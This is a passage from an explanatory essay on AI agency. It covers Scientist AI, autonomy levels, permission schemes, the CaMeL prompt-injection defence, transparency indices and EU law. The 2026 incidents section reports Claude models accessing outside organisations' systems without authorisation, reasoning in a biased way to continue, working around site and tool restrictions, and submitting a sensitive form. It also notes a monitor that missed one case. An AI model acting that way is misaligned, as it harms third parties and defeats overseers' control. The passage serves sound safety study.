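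If an agent needs all three pillars (intelligence, affordances and goals), a system that lacks any one of them is not an agent. A thermostat can turn on the heating and in a thin sense has a goal, but it has almost no intelligence. A brilliant planner that can't send messages to anyone has no affordances. An encyclopaedia that answered every question correctly would be useful and in some sense intelligent, but it would have no goals because it would not favour one outcome over another.

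Intelligence, the ability to act and goal-directedness are all matters of degree, so developers can limit one without removing it. Bengio and colleagues suggest restricting an AI to one field of knowledge, reducing the range of actions it can take, or making it plan only a short way ahead. LawZero wants to keep the intelligence and limit the ability to act and goal-directedness. Goal-directedness is the harder of those two to limit, because a developer can list a system's tools but can't list its goals in the same way.

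Bengio and colleagues think today's training methods give AI systems goals by accident. A model that learns to imitate human writing may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation. Further training then rewards the model for answers people approve of, which can include flattery or deception. Their claim covers only these two training methods, so a different method might avoid the problem.

### How Scientist AI would work

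*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main component, the Predictor, is trained and used.

1. Software rewrites the training data so that each record is either a fact or a claim someone made. Only measurements, results of computations and proven statements count as facts. A web page that says the Earth is flat becomes a record that its author said so.
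2. The Predictor learns to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given some context. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, which is what results from taking a broad set of starting probabilities and updating them on all the data.
3. A second component, the Explainer, suggests unobserved statements that might account for the data. If a doctor wrote that a drug works, one of them must be "the drug works". The Predictor then has to estimate whether the claim is true, and not just whether doctors would say it.
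4. When somebody uses the system, a guardrail estimates how much releasing the answer would raise the chance of a specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase is too large, the system gives no answer.

The system could help scientists form hypotheses, or act as a guardrail that checks the actions an ordinary AI agent proposes. The guardrail measures risk in log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), so an increase from 1% to 2% counts for about as much as one from 0.01% to 0.02%.

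The training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in it rewards the Predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. If a developer released several versions and kept the one whose forecasts turned out most accurate, this would favour versions that make the world easier to predict, for example by steering customers towards habits. LawZero's rules forbid such selection and allow developers to compare versions only on data they already have. The Predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers.

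Formally, Bengio and colleagues consider ways of reshuffling possible futures that leave the past and the starting probabilities unchanged. They require training to treat a predictor and its reshuffled counterpart alike. In one of their examples, a counter moves one step left or right at a time, and published forecasts influence which way it goes. A predictor could choose forecasts that push the counter towards 10, but one that is itself consequence-invariant couldn't, because left and right are mirror images in this example and it would have to push equally towards −10. It could still push the counter towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They require only the training process, not the predictor, to be invariant, since a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors.

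### LawZero's theorem

A perfectly trained Predictor would match the posterior, but real training stops short of that. The theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor along the way. A predictor is dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. The theorem states that at every step of training,

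chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

All possible predictors can be sorted into bands by their distance from the posterior, as measured by the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within any band. If R were one in a billion and C were 100, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in ten million.

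Within every band, the dangerous share is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too. This proof assumes that a finite C exists and that training never reaches predictors that had no chance of appearing at the start. Showing that C × R is small is the difficult part. If C were a billion in this example, the bound would be 1, and the theorem would be useless because a share can never exceed 1.

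Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users before a certain large-scale harm occurred. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards harm.

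The figure of 10^−20,000 is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But errors in neural networks are often related. A single error, such as learning that flattery is harmless, might make a predictor misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of predictors had that error, about 1% would be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues accept that their estimate of rarity can fail if harmful errors match the most common differences among predictors in a band.

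They also say that nobody can directly compute R or C in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute a claim that R is small, but failing to find them would prove little. The argument also depends on the assumptions that the starting probabilities and the data are neutral, and that a perfect Predictor behind the guardrail would be safe enough. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes from missing data, or agents built on top of the Predictor.

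*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, says that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The paper supports the weaker claim that the same training objective favours both. Its argument for accuracy assumes ample data and computing power, and it doesn't test whether a Scientist AI could match an ordinary language model trained on the same budget.

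So far, LawZero has published a design and a mathematical argument for Scientist AI, but no test results from a trained version. The paper lists requirements for the software that rewrites the training data but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. LawZero has run experiments on existing models, including one in which Llama, Olmo and Qwen models detected when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, often with perfect accuracy. This bears on whether a model could detect that it is in training, but it doesn't test the new design. Scientist AI is therefore an argument that capable non-agentic AI is possible, but not yet a working example like the batch-invariant kernels that made language models repeatable.

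### Simulated agents, self-fulfilling forecasts and short loops

A system that predicts what a skilled fraudster will write next may have to work out what would fool the victim, which is the same planning the fraudster does. Gwern thought the risk of dangerous planning inside a tool was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, trained only to predict text, turned out to imitate agents well. Bengio and colleagues reply that a scientist can model an agent without sharing its goals. Their design treats the fraudster's words as evidence about the fraudster rather than as text to continue.

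This reply works for the ideal Predictor, which outputs only a probability. It is less certain to work for a real network, which might develop an internal process with its own aims and give misleading estimates. The Explainer makes some of the reasoning visible, but Bengio and colleagues accept that the network could hold beliefs it never puts into words. They argue that a process with its own aims would still have to coordinate its errors, so their defence again depends on R and C.

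A forecast can also influence events without the system planning it. Suppose a system forecasts the chance that a bank's customers will rush to withdraw their money. If it publishes 5%, they stay calm and the true chance is 5%, but if it publishes 90%, they panic and the true chance is 90%. Both forecasts are accurate, so choosing between them requires some other criterion. The 2025 proposal was to forecast what would happen if the system had no influence on the world. In the 2026 design, separate software chooses between equally accurate forecasts by rules that people can inspect, such as taking the one with the lower risk of harm. Either way, people have to decide how the system may influence the outcome.

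The simplest objection is that anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent with a few lines of code.

1. List some possible actions.
2. For each one, ask the predictor how likely the goal is if somebody takes that action.
3. Carry out the action with the highest probability.
4. Record what happened and start again.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system may be agentic even if its Predictor is not. When they discuss the worry that agents would outcompete a pure predictor, they propose putting any agency the system needs into code that people can audit. The goal would then be in the second line of the loop, where anyone can read it, instead of somewhere in billions of weights. That would be an advantage over an agent whose goals come from training, provided that the predictor is honest and the person who wrote the goal chose it well.

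A working Scientist AI would refute the claim that every highly capable model must have goals of its own, but people could still choose to run it in a loop as an agent. Karnofsky's separation has the same weakness, because a programmer who can replace "carry out the action" with "display the action" can just as easily change it back.

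## The same model with more or less freedom to act

A model can be given many levels of freedom, from only giving advice to acting without supervision. Researchers can find out how much of an agent's behaviour comes from its level of freedom by changing either the level or the model while keeping the other fixed.

### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five roles that an agent's user could have, while the model, tools, computer and request stay the same. The agent can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate the programs on the user's computer. The user asks it to help her understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

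1. *Operator.* The user plans the work and does most of it. When she opens a search engine, the agent suggests search terms. It summarises a report when she clicks a button, and suggests code when she starts to analyse data.
2. *Collaborator.* The agent drafts a plan, and she edits it. She gives it the reports to read and keeps the data analysis for herself. When it can't open an article behind a paywall, it tells her, and she decides to skip the article. She can take over its work at any time.
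3. *Consultant.* The agent does most of the planning and the work but asks for her views. She might tell it to leave out the statistics until she has seen its research questions, and it then rewrites the plan. She can pause it and ask for changes, but she can't take over.
4. *Approver.* The agent shows her its plan without waiting for comments, and chooses the datasets itself. It contacts her only when it needs something from her, such as a password or her approval for the format of the report.
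5. *Observer.* The agent does everything, from the plan to the finished report. She can read its log and switch it off, but she can't give it any further instructions. If something blocks its way, it keeps trying until it gets past the obstacle or finds a route around it.

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. They outline agents at different levels of autonomy without testing them, but they cite existing products as examples, such as Microsoft's Copilot at the first level and OpenAI's Operator at the second.

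Autonomy is also separate from affordances, which are the actions and information available to a system in its environment. An agent whose only tool is a calculator might run all day without supervision. Another might have a browser, a terminal and an e-mail account but ask its user before using any of them.

Two neighbouring levels may differ very little in practice. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can earn money once its user clicks "approve", which poses about the same risk as an agent that needs no click. They also worry that users will stop paying attention and approve whatever the agent proposes. An agent whose user does this is in effect working at level 5.

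### What an agent can do and what it may do

Some researchers use "autonomy" to mean a capacity rather than a design decision. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) defines it as an agent's capacity to operate without external guidance, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) also defines it as a capacity. In this sense, an agent that could do a week's work alone is highly autonomous even if its owner makes it ask permission for every step. "AI is becoming more autonomous" can therefore mean that models are getting better at working alone or that companies are letting them do so more often, and each claim needs its own evidence.

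Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, use separate five-point scales for what an agent is able to do and what it is permitted to do. They work for the oil company ExxonMobil, which has to decide how much freedom to give its own agents. An agent's ability sets the highest feasible level of permission. The company then chooses a level at or below that, depending on what could go wrong, whether anyone could reverse it and who would be accountable. They compare an agent restricted in this way to an employee who could do a job alone but still needs a manager's approval.

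They describe two systems in use. One finds gaps in data from drilling sensors, works out what caused them and starts jobs to fill them. They rate it at level 4, meaning it can work towards a goal without step-by-step supervision. The company using it runs it at level 3, where a person approves consequential actions, because a bad repair could corrupt other data that depends on it. The company could also limit the system to giving advice, and lift that limit later, without reassessing what it can do.

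The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas wells. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but the company allows it only to give advice. Nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well, and there is often no independent way to check the system's conclusions.

These systems have less freedom than their abilities allow, which shows that a capable agent need not act unsupervised. They are weaker evidence about the most capable agents. In the data-repair system, for example, each component usually takes only three or four steps of reasoning, because language models are less reliable over longer chains. Zheng and colleagues also rated their own company's systems and leave measuring the effects of the restrictions to future work.

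Feng and colleagues suggest a way to measure how much supervision an agent needs. A tester first runs it on a set of tasks with no help. If its success rate is too low, she runs it again and lets it ask for approvals, then for advice, and so on until it succeeds often enough. This would show the highest level of autonomy at which the agent works well. People could still choose to run it at a lower level, since even an agent that passes with no help can ask for approval.

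The result would also apply to only one set-up. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the same model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and surroundings. On their 0-to-5 scale of an agent's power to affect the world, an agent with intermediate control scores 2 in a simulation and 4 in a physical environment, while an agent that can only observe scores 0 in any environment. For a similar reason, Feng and colleagues propose certificates of autonomy that lapse if the developer changes the agent's tools or environment.

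### Approval and reversibility

An action may be impossible to undo even if a person approved it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) treats approval and reversibility as separate questions. Whether the agent needs approval depends on how the developer sets up the work, while reversibility depends on the action itself and what it would take to reverse it. The table shows what an agent in a benefits office might do in each case.

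| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| An official approves each action | Adds a draft note to a file after the official agrees | Sends a final decision after the official approves it |
| The agent acts alone | Adds draft notes by itself | Pays out money by itself |

Safin and Balta argue that the two questions are linked in practice. An agent that works alone has fewer people to catch its mistakes, so its tools should be less dangerous. They think an agent that reads new laws all day and posts summaries for staff can safely work alone, because it can't change any official record. A powerful tool that has irreversible effects can also be acceptable if a person triggers every use.

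Developers can give an AI system more or less freedom to act without changing the model. They can let the model only read a database in one office and let the same model write to it in another. They can make the agent save drafts that take effect only when somebody confirms them, which turns an irreversible action into a reversible one. They can also build a check into a tool so that the tool rejects forbidden requests, whatever the model writes.

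In one of Safin and Balta's examples, a public body uses an agent to sort incoming documents and e-mail them to the right department. In an earlier design, an expert confirmed every e-mail. As the sorting became more accurate, the designers dropped this step, and the agent now refers a document to an expert only when its confidence is low. Safin and Balta count sending these e-mails as reversible, because a recipient can notice a mistake. That seems generous, since noticing the mistake doesn't undo the disclosure of a confidential letter to the wrong department.

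### What restriction costs

Approving an agent's actions takes time. If an agent takes 240 actions an hour and a person needs ten seconds to check each one, she spends 40 minutes of every hour checking and will probably start to skim. If she checks only the 12 actions that would be hard to undo, she needs two minutes, but somebody first has to identify them. Feng and colleagues note that users can also make the results worse, for example when the material is too complex for them to follow.

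Some restrictions require no human approval. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, presents CaMeL, a system that limits how outside text can affect an agent's plan. An ordinary agent reads a web page or an e-mail and then decides what to do next, so a stranger's text can influence its actions. With CaMeL, the agent fixes its plan before it reads any such text. For example, if a user asks it to find the date of the next budget meeting in her e-mail and add it to her calendar, the agent plans both steps before it reads any of her e-mail.

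1. One language model, the planner, sees only her request. It writes a short program that searches her e-mail, extracts a date and creates a calendar entry.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
3. A second language model reads the e-mail and returns the date. It has no tools, so it can't act on anything else in the message.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the data against a set of rules. For example, a rule might forbid sending a private document to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

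Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of office, banking and travel tasks. Agents restricted by CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with a guarantee of security, about one-twelfth fewer than the 84% that unrestricted agents completed.

Some of the difficulty comes from missing documentation. The planner writes code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs a description of the format. An ordinary agent can read the output when it arrives. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, reports that CaMeL needed such descriptions to do reasonably well on two benchmarks. Writing them is a modest job, done once for each set of tools.

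Some tasks would still fail even with better documentation or a cleverer planner. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list in a file, the planner can't write the steps, because it isn't allowed to read the list. Any system that commits to its whole plan before reading a text will fail when the plan depends on that text. A developer could let the agent plan again after reading the list, but this would weaken the protection.

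A loss of seven percentage points would be worth accepting for an agent that handles bank transfers, but perhaps not for one that sorts holiday photographs. The result comes from one design, one set of tasks and the models of 2025, so it doesn't show how large the loss would be under other restrictions.

### The incidents of 2026

People chose the limits on CaMeL and the ExxonMobil systems, but in 2026 several agents ran under limits that were missing or incomplete. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security exercises built by the same outside partner. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the security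 safeguards of the released products. They worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without human input, which is close to Feng and colleagues' fifth level.

Much of the evidence suggests that the set-up allowed these incidents to happen. Anthropic believes that none of them would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. It also found that a later product's security filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. In the fourth incident, the model first tried to abandon its task but found no way to do so, and a working way to quit might have prevented what followed.

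Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, whose testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In all five cases, the model could reach outside systems because of how people had configured the test, whether or not they intended to allow this.

But the models' own tendencies also mattered. Anthropic reran parts of Mythos 5's incident with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model was more willing to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but it hardly changed its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, and then it stopped. Claude Opus 4.7 had already recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

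Anthropic also put several models through a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Unlike Feng and colleagues, it kept the set-up the same and changed the model. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Because all three had the same permissions, permissions alone can't explain the difference. The exact percentages may not carry over to real systems, since the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

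Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm in order to finish a task, and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Both are dispositions of the trained model, so an operator can't remove them by withdrawing a permission. Anthropic searched the training data and found no single cause. But these dispositions aren't essential to language models. Biased reasoning has become less common in successive Claude models, and Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced it. Changing a disposition through training takes more work than closing a network connection, and the result is harder to verify.

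Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers milder cases, sorted into four categories. In two of these, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. One involved data that a website had restricted, and the other involved limits in Claude's own tool for reading web pages. In a third category, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Anthropic says the cases had minimal impact and considers them much less severe than the security incidents.

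*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company then cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The cut will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Internet access was thus a setting the company could change within days, while the tendency to work around restrictions remained.

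All six models in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) did worse in safety tests than in comparable situations with real users. The study examined how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for improved its results if the description was correct and worsened them if it was wrong. A model that misunderstands a test may therefore seem more reckless than it would be in ordinary use. However, a better average in ordinary use doesn't rule out rare, serious failures, and some of Anthropic's October cases came from internal use rather than tests.

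### What a tool limit removes

A working limit on an agent's tools prevents certain effects whatever the model is like inside. An agent with no outside connection can't submit a form on a government website, whether it is careful or reckless. We can know this without reading its weights, which is a considerable advantage when the system is opaque. Similarly, we can prove that a cap on an agent's steps and time will stop it, even if we don't understand the agent.

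But the limit has to be real and cover every route. The prompts in the security exercises described a limit that didn't exist, and in October Claude found a way around the limits in the web-reading tool. Safin and Balta are right that a check inside a tool is more reliable than an instruction to the model, but it stops only the requests that its rules cover. Removing the tool is cruder but leaves fewer gaps.

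An agent without tools, like tool AI, can still do harm by giving bad advice that people don't recognise as bad. Limiting a model's tools also doesn't change its abilities or dispositions. Behind a complete barrier, a model that would act recklessly 80% of the time is no more dangerous to outside systems than one that would do so 30% of the time, but the difference matters if the barrier has a gap or a customer connects the model to the internet. A model's disposition can also weaken other safeguards. Anthropic found in a test that a monitor reading the model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. Monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught the same kind of behaviour.

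Cutting off internet access also makes a model's dispositions harder to study. Anthropic's internal evaluations can no longer harm real websites, but they can't directly test whether a newer model would respect those websites' restrictions.

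## What developers ship, and why they converge

Surveys of products can show how often companies restrict an agent's tools, let customers fix a seed, or publish what they know about their models. But a property found in every product may still be a choice. For example, none of the 13 companies in the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests it reports scores on. Each company has its own training data and could check for overlap, so not disclosing it is a choice.

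### What companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. It used 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use. The team contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports, and the team compiled reports on six others from public sources. Two people scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores.

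The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. These averages probably exaggerate the decline, because the team made many indicators stricter, kept only nine of the hundred unchanged, and scored four companies for the first time. Those four got between 14 and 32, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website. The nine companies scored in both years lost only five or six points on average.

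Some companies became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. In 2025, neither company disclosed the equivalent information. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

Most of the indicators measure secrecy, which is only one source of opacity. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but someone who read its whole report still couldn't explain why its model gave a particular answer.

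Companies differ widely in how much they disclose. IBM met all 34 indicators about data, computing and other inputs, while Midjourney and Mistral met none. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends largely on each company's choices. However, IBM may have less to lose by disclosing. It estimates that its model cost about $10 million in total, and the developers of the models that probably took the most computing power disclose the least about how much they used.

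### Whether users can read the reasoning

One indicator does concern individual answers, measuring whether users can see the text a model writes before its final answer. Anthropic hides this text by default from developers who use several recent Claude models. According to Anthropic's instructions for Claude Opus 5, the reasoning part of each response is empty unless the developer asks for a summary. Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the same default.

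Customers can turn on summaries of Claude Fable 5.1's reasoning with one setting, so this part of the opacity is easy to reduce, but a summary may leave out the step that mattered. Customers also can't write the beginning of the model's response and let it continue, because Anthropic rejects such requests with an error. As a result, they can't edit the model's written reasoning to test whether the answer depends on it. Anthropic's researchers can presumably still run this test, so the same model is more opaque to customers than to Anthropic.

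Products built on these models also differ in how much they show. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that 10 of 30 agents showed their reasoning and a detailed record of their actions. Another six showed summarised reasoning without the details of each tool call.

### Seeds and temperatures

In 2023, OpenAI introduced a seed setting for developers and promised "mostly deterministic" outputs if every other setting stayed the same. Each response also included a code that changed when the company updated its systems. Microsoft added a similar feature to its own service for OpenAI's models. Google's Gemini models accept a seed as well, but the same request with the same seed can still get different answers.

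OpenAI's customers seem to have less control now. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that OpenAI has deprecated the seed in its older interface, meaning it advises against using it, and that the newer interface has no seed setting. Users in another thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, found that GPT-5 models rejected the temperature setting. According to an error message one of them quotes, a small GPT-5 model supports only the default value of 1. A version of GPT-5 made for chat accepted other temperatures. These are user reports about one generation of models, so they may not apply to OpenAI's current ones.

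Anthropic made a similar change in 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature and the settings that limit which tokens can be sampled, according to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists the same change for Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error if a developer tries to change the temperature, according to LiteLLM, a program that passes requests to different providers. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts these settings.

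Customers can't get greedy decoding from the newer models because the companies removed the control for it. Nobody had discovered that these models need random output, and the companies could put the control back.

A provider may want to control the sampling itself so that all its text carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the text as machine-written. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), text from several Claude models now carries a watermark, but text from Sonnet 4.6 may lack it if the customer has changed the temperature. Another possible reason is that reasoning models tend to get stuck in loops at low temperatures, and customers would probably blame the model.

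Even where these settings exist, they don't guarantee identical answers on a busy server. A customer who needs identical answers can run an open model in the deterministic mode of vLLM or SGLang. Gond and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that deterministic inference was "largely confined to debugging and verification". They didn't survey providers, but their remark fits the settings that providers offer. DeepSeek reportedly used batch-invariant kernels to train its V4 model. Developers may adopt repeatability first in their own training, where small numerical differences can ruin an expensive run.

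### How much freedom agents get

Staufer and colleagues looked at 95 candidate agents and selected 30 that were available by the end of 2025. Each had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, change things on a computer, and handle loosely specified requests. It also had to be widely used or come from a prominent company. The team recorded 45 facts about each agent from public documents and sent the results to the companies for correction, but only four replied with substantive comments.

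They rated autonomy on Feng and colleagues' five levels, from 1, where the user directs the work, to 5, where the user only watches.

| Type of agent | Number | Usual level |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Business platforms, while a customer designs an agent | 13 | 1 to 2 |
| The same platforms, once the agent is running | | 3 to 5 |

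These figures show that companies sell agents with very different degrees of autonomy. Almost all of the 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the model family alone can't explain why one product waits for the user after every turn and another starts work whenever an e-mail arrives, even at night. The figures can't show that AI products in general are autonomous, because the team left out products that weren't, such as spam filters and translation programs.

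The sample is also less varied than it looks, because its thirty products are built on three model families and their designs are not fully independent. If Anthropic removes a setting from its models, every product that runs on them loses it at once.

Companies also differ in when their agents ask for permission. Some programming agents ask before they edit a file or run a command. Browser agents more often ask only before risky steps, such as payments. ChatGPT Agent asks before it completes a purchase, but Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, continues on its own once the user has started it. HubSpot, which sells sales and marketing software, requires approval by default when a customer creates an agent, although agents that start automatically can run without approval.

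The companies disclose much less about safety than about features. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Four agents had no documented way for the user to stop them. Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight categories. The team looked only at public information and didn't test the agents itself, so a company with an empty entry may still have tested its agent.

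### Speed

A provider that serves more requests with the same chips earns more, so it will normally use the fastest kernels, even if their output varies. Deterministic inference is still slower, but the gap has shrunk since 2025, and speed should become a weaker reason to accept variation as the software improves.

With a system like LLM-42, a provider wouldn't have to slow down every customer's requests, and it could charge a little more for those marked as deterministic. Providers would be more likely to offer this option if auditors or courts began to demand reproducible answers. The open-source projects vLLM and SGLang have already added a mode for repeatable output because users asked for it, though it isn't the default in either.

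Greedy decoding takes no more computation than sampling, so speed doesn't explain the missing temperature settings. Developers could still omit them even if deterministic inference added no overhead.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Neural networks are one of her main examples. Researchers worked out the basic methods decades before the networks became useful, and progress sped up once they ran the networks on graphics chips developed for video games. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

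Today's chips are most efficient at multiplying large tables of numbers with few zeros, which puts OpenAI's readable sparse transformers at a disadvantage because nearly all their weights are zero. A chip that skipped the zeros efficiently would help, but keeping larger sparse models simple would be just as hard.

Software can have the same effect. Gond and colleagues timed two kernels running one common matrix multiplication on the same chip. The standard kernel, from the chipmaker's own library, reached 527 trillion operations per second, and Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant kernel reached 194 trillion. Part of the gap arises because only the standard kernel uses some of the chip's newer features. Engineers could write batch-invariant kernels that use these features, but they would have to repeat much of the work for each new model and chip.

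Hardware would probably be the slowest cause of convergence to respond to new laws or customers. A new kind of chip takes years and a great deal of money to develop, and chipmakers design for the models that people already run. But hardware can change, as the switch to graphics chips shows.

The hardware lottery is also easy to overuse as an explanation. Nobody can rerun the last twenty years with different chips, so it's hard to tell whether a design lost because it didn't suit the available chips or would have lost anyway. Some readable designs, such as Steerling's concept layer, also don't need special hardware.

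### Trade secrets

Google told the index's team that figures on computing power "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach", especially when combined with other details. It also mentioned the risk of people reverse-engineering its models. Anthropic said the information was proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues add that developers facing copyright lawsuits have a reason not to say what they trained on.

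These motives don't make secrecy inevitable. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business customer takes on some of a model's risks and therefore wants to know more about it. IBM advertises its models on this basis, and its score rose from 64 to 95 in a year. Amazon also sells mainly to businesses but scored only 39, so having business customers doesn't guarantee a high score.

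Companies have also moved in the other direction. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18. The model it submitted in 2024 had public weights, and its flagship in 2025 did not. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the four highest-scoring models on one index of ability were closed and the next four were open. It also reports that a major American lab had just gone back to releasing weights. Public weights let outsiders study a model's neurons, but none of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the full description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

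Rules can affect how developers build and document a model from the start. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for the public sector, scored 39 models on 21 documentation questions based on the European Union's AI Act. Apertus 70B, which a Swiss group designed with the Act in mind, came first with 38 points out of 42. The average was 26.9. Apertus 70B's high score is unsurprising, since the questions were based on the Act. The smaller Apertus model scored 32, only one point more than eight models from large American companies.

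Companies may also respond to new rules by disclosing more to regulators but not to the public. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations, warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly focus on private disclosure. Such disclosure can make a model less opaque to officials without making it any clearer to someone denied a loan because of its output.

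Secrecy is only part of why developers converge on opaque systems. If every company published its weights, data and training code, the networks would still contain billions of numbers whose function nobody has identified.

### Customers who want agents

ChatGPT and Perplexity both came out in 2022 as services that answered questions, and their developers later gave them the ability to act. Of the 30 agents in the index, 24 came out or gained major new abilities to act in 2024 or 2025. Within about three years, the default for a leading AI product changed from writing text to carrying out tasks.

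Customers showed some interest in such products. Staufer and colleagues cite a summer 2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. They caution that such reports are prone to hype and conflicts of interest. Experimenting is also a weak sign of demand, because a company that tries an agent for a month and drops it counts the same as one that relies on it.

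If Gwern is right that people who approve every step fall behind those who don't, demand for autonomy should grow as agents become more reliable. But buyers don't all want the same amount, and even one company might let an agent tidy its customer records overnight while insisting on approving every refund. Demand could fall if insurers refused to cover unsupervised agents, or if courts held companies liable for whatever their agents bought or sent.

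Owners of the websites that browser agents use can also influence what developers ship. Six of the 30 agents identify themselves to websites in a way that resembles an ordinary person's browser. Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent. If large websites began to block agents that act without a person's approval, developers would have a commercial reason to restore the approval step, and they could do so without retraining the model.

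## What laws assume about AI, and what they demand anyway

Lawmakers can require an approval step or a readable explanation even when customers don't ask for one. To do so, they have to decide which properties of AI a developer could change and which ones courts and injured people must work around. European Union (EU) laws are good evidence of these decisions because they open with numbered recitals that give the reasons for each rule.

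### From "many AI technologies" to "AI"

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a White Paper on AI in February 2020. It lists opacity, complexity, unpredictability and partially autonomous behaviour as characteristics of "many AI technologies". The Commission was concerned that these characteristics could make laws hard to enforce. It is difficult to show that a decision broke the law if nobody can check how the system reached it. Someone hit by a self-driving car may also struggle to prove that the car had a defect and that the defect caused the accident.

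The word "many" leaves room for exceptions, but two pages later the Commission drops it and writes of "the key characteristics of AI" and the "opaqueness of AI" in general. The White Paper doesn't argue that every AI system must be opaque. It didn't need to, because opacity hinders enforcement if many of the systems in use are opaque, whether or not their developers could have built them differently.

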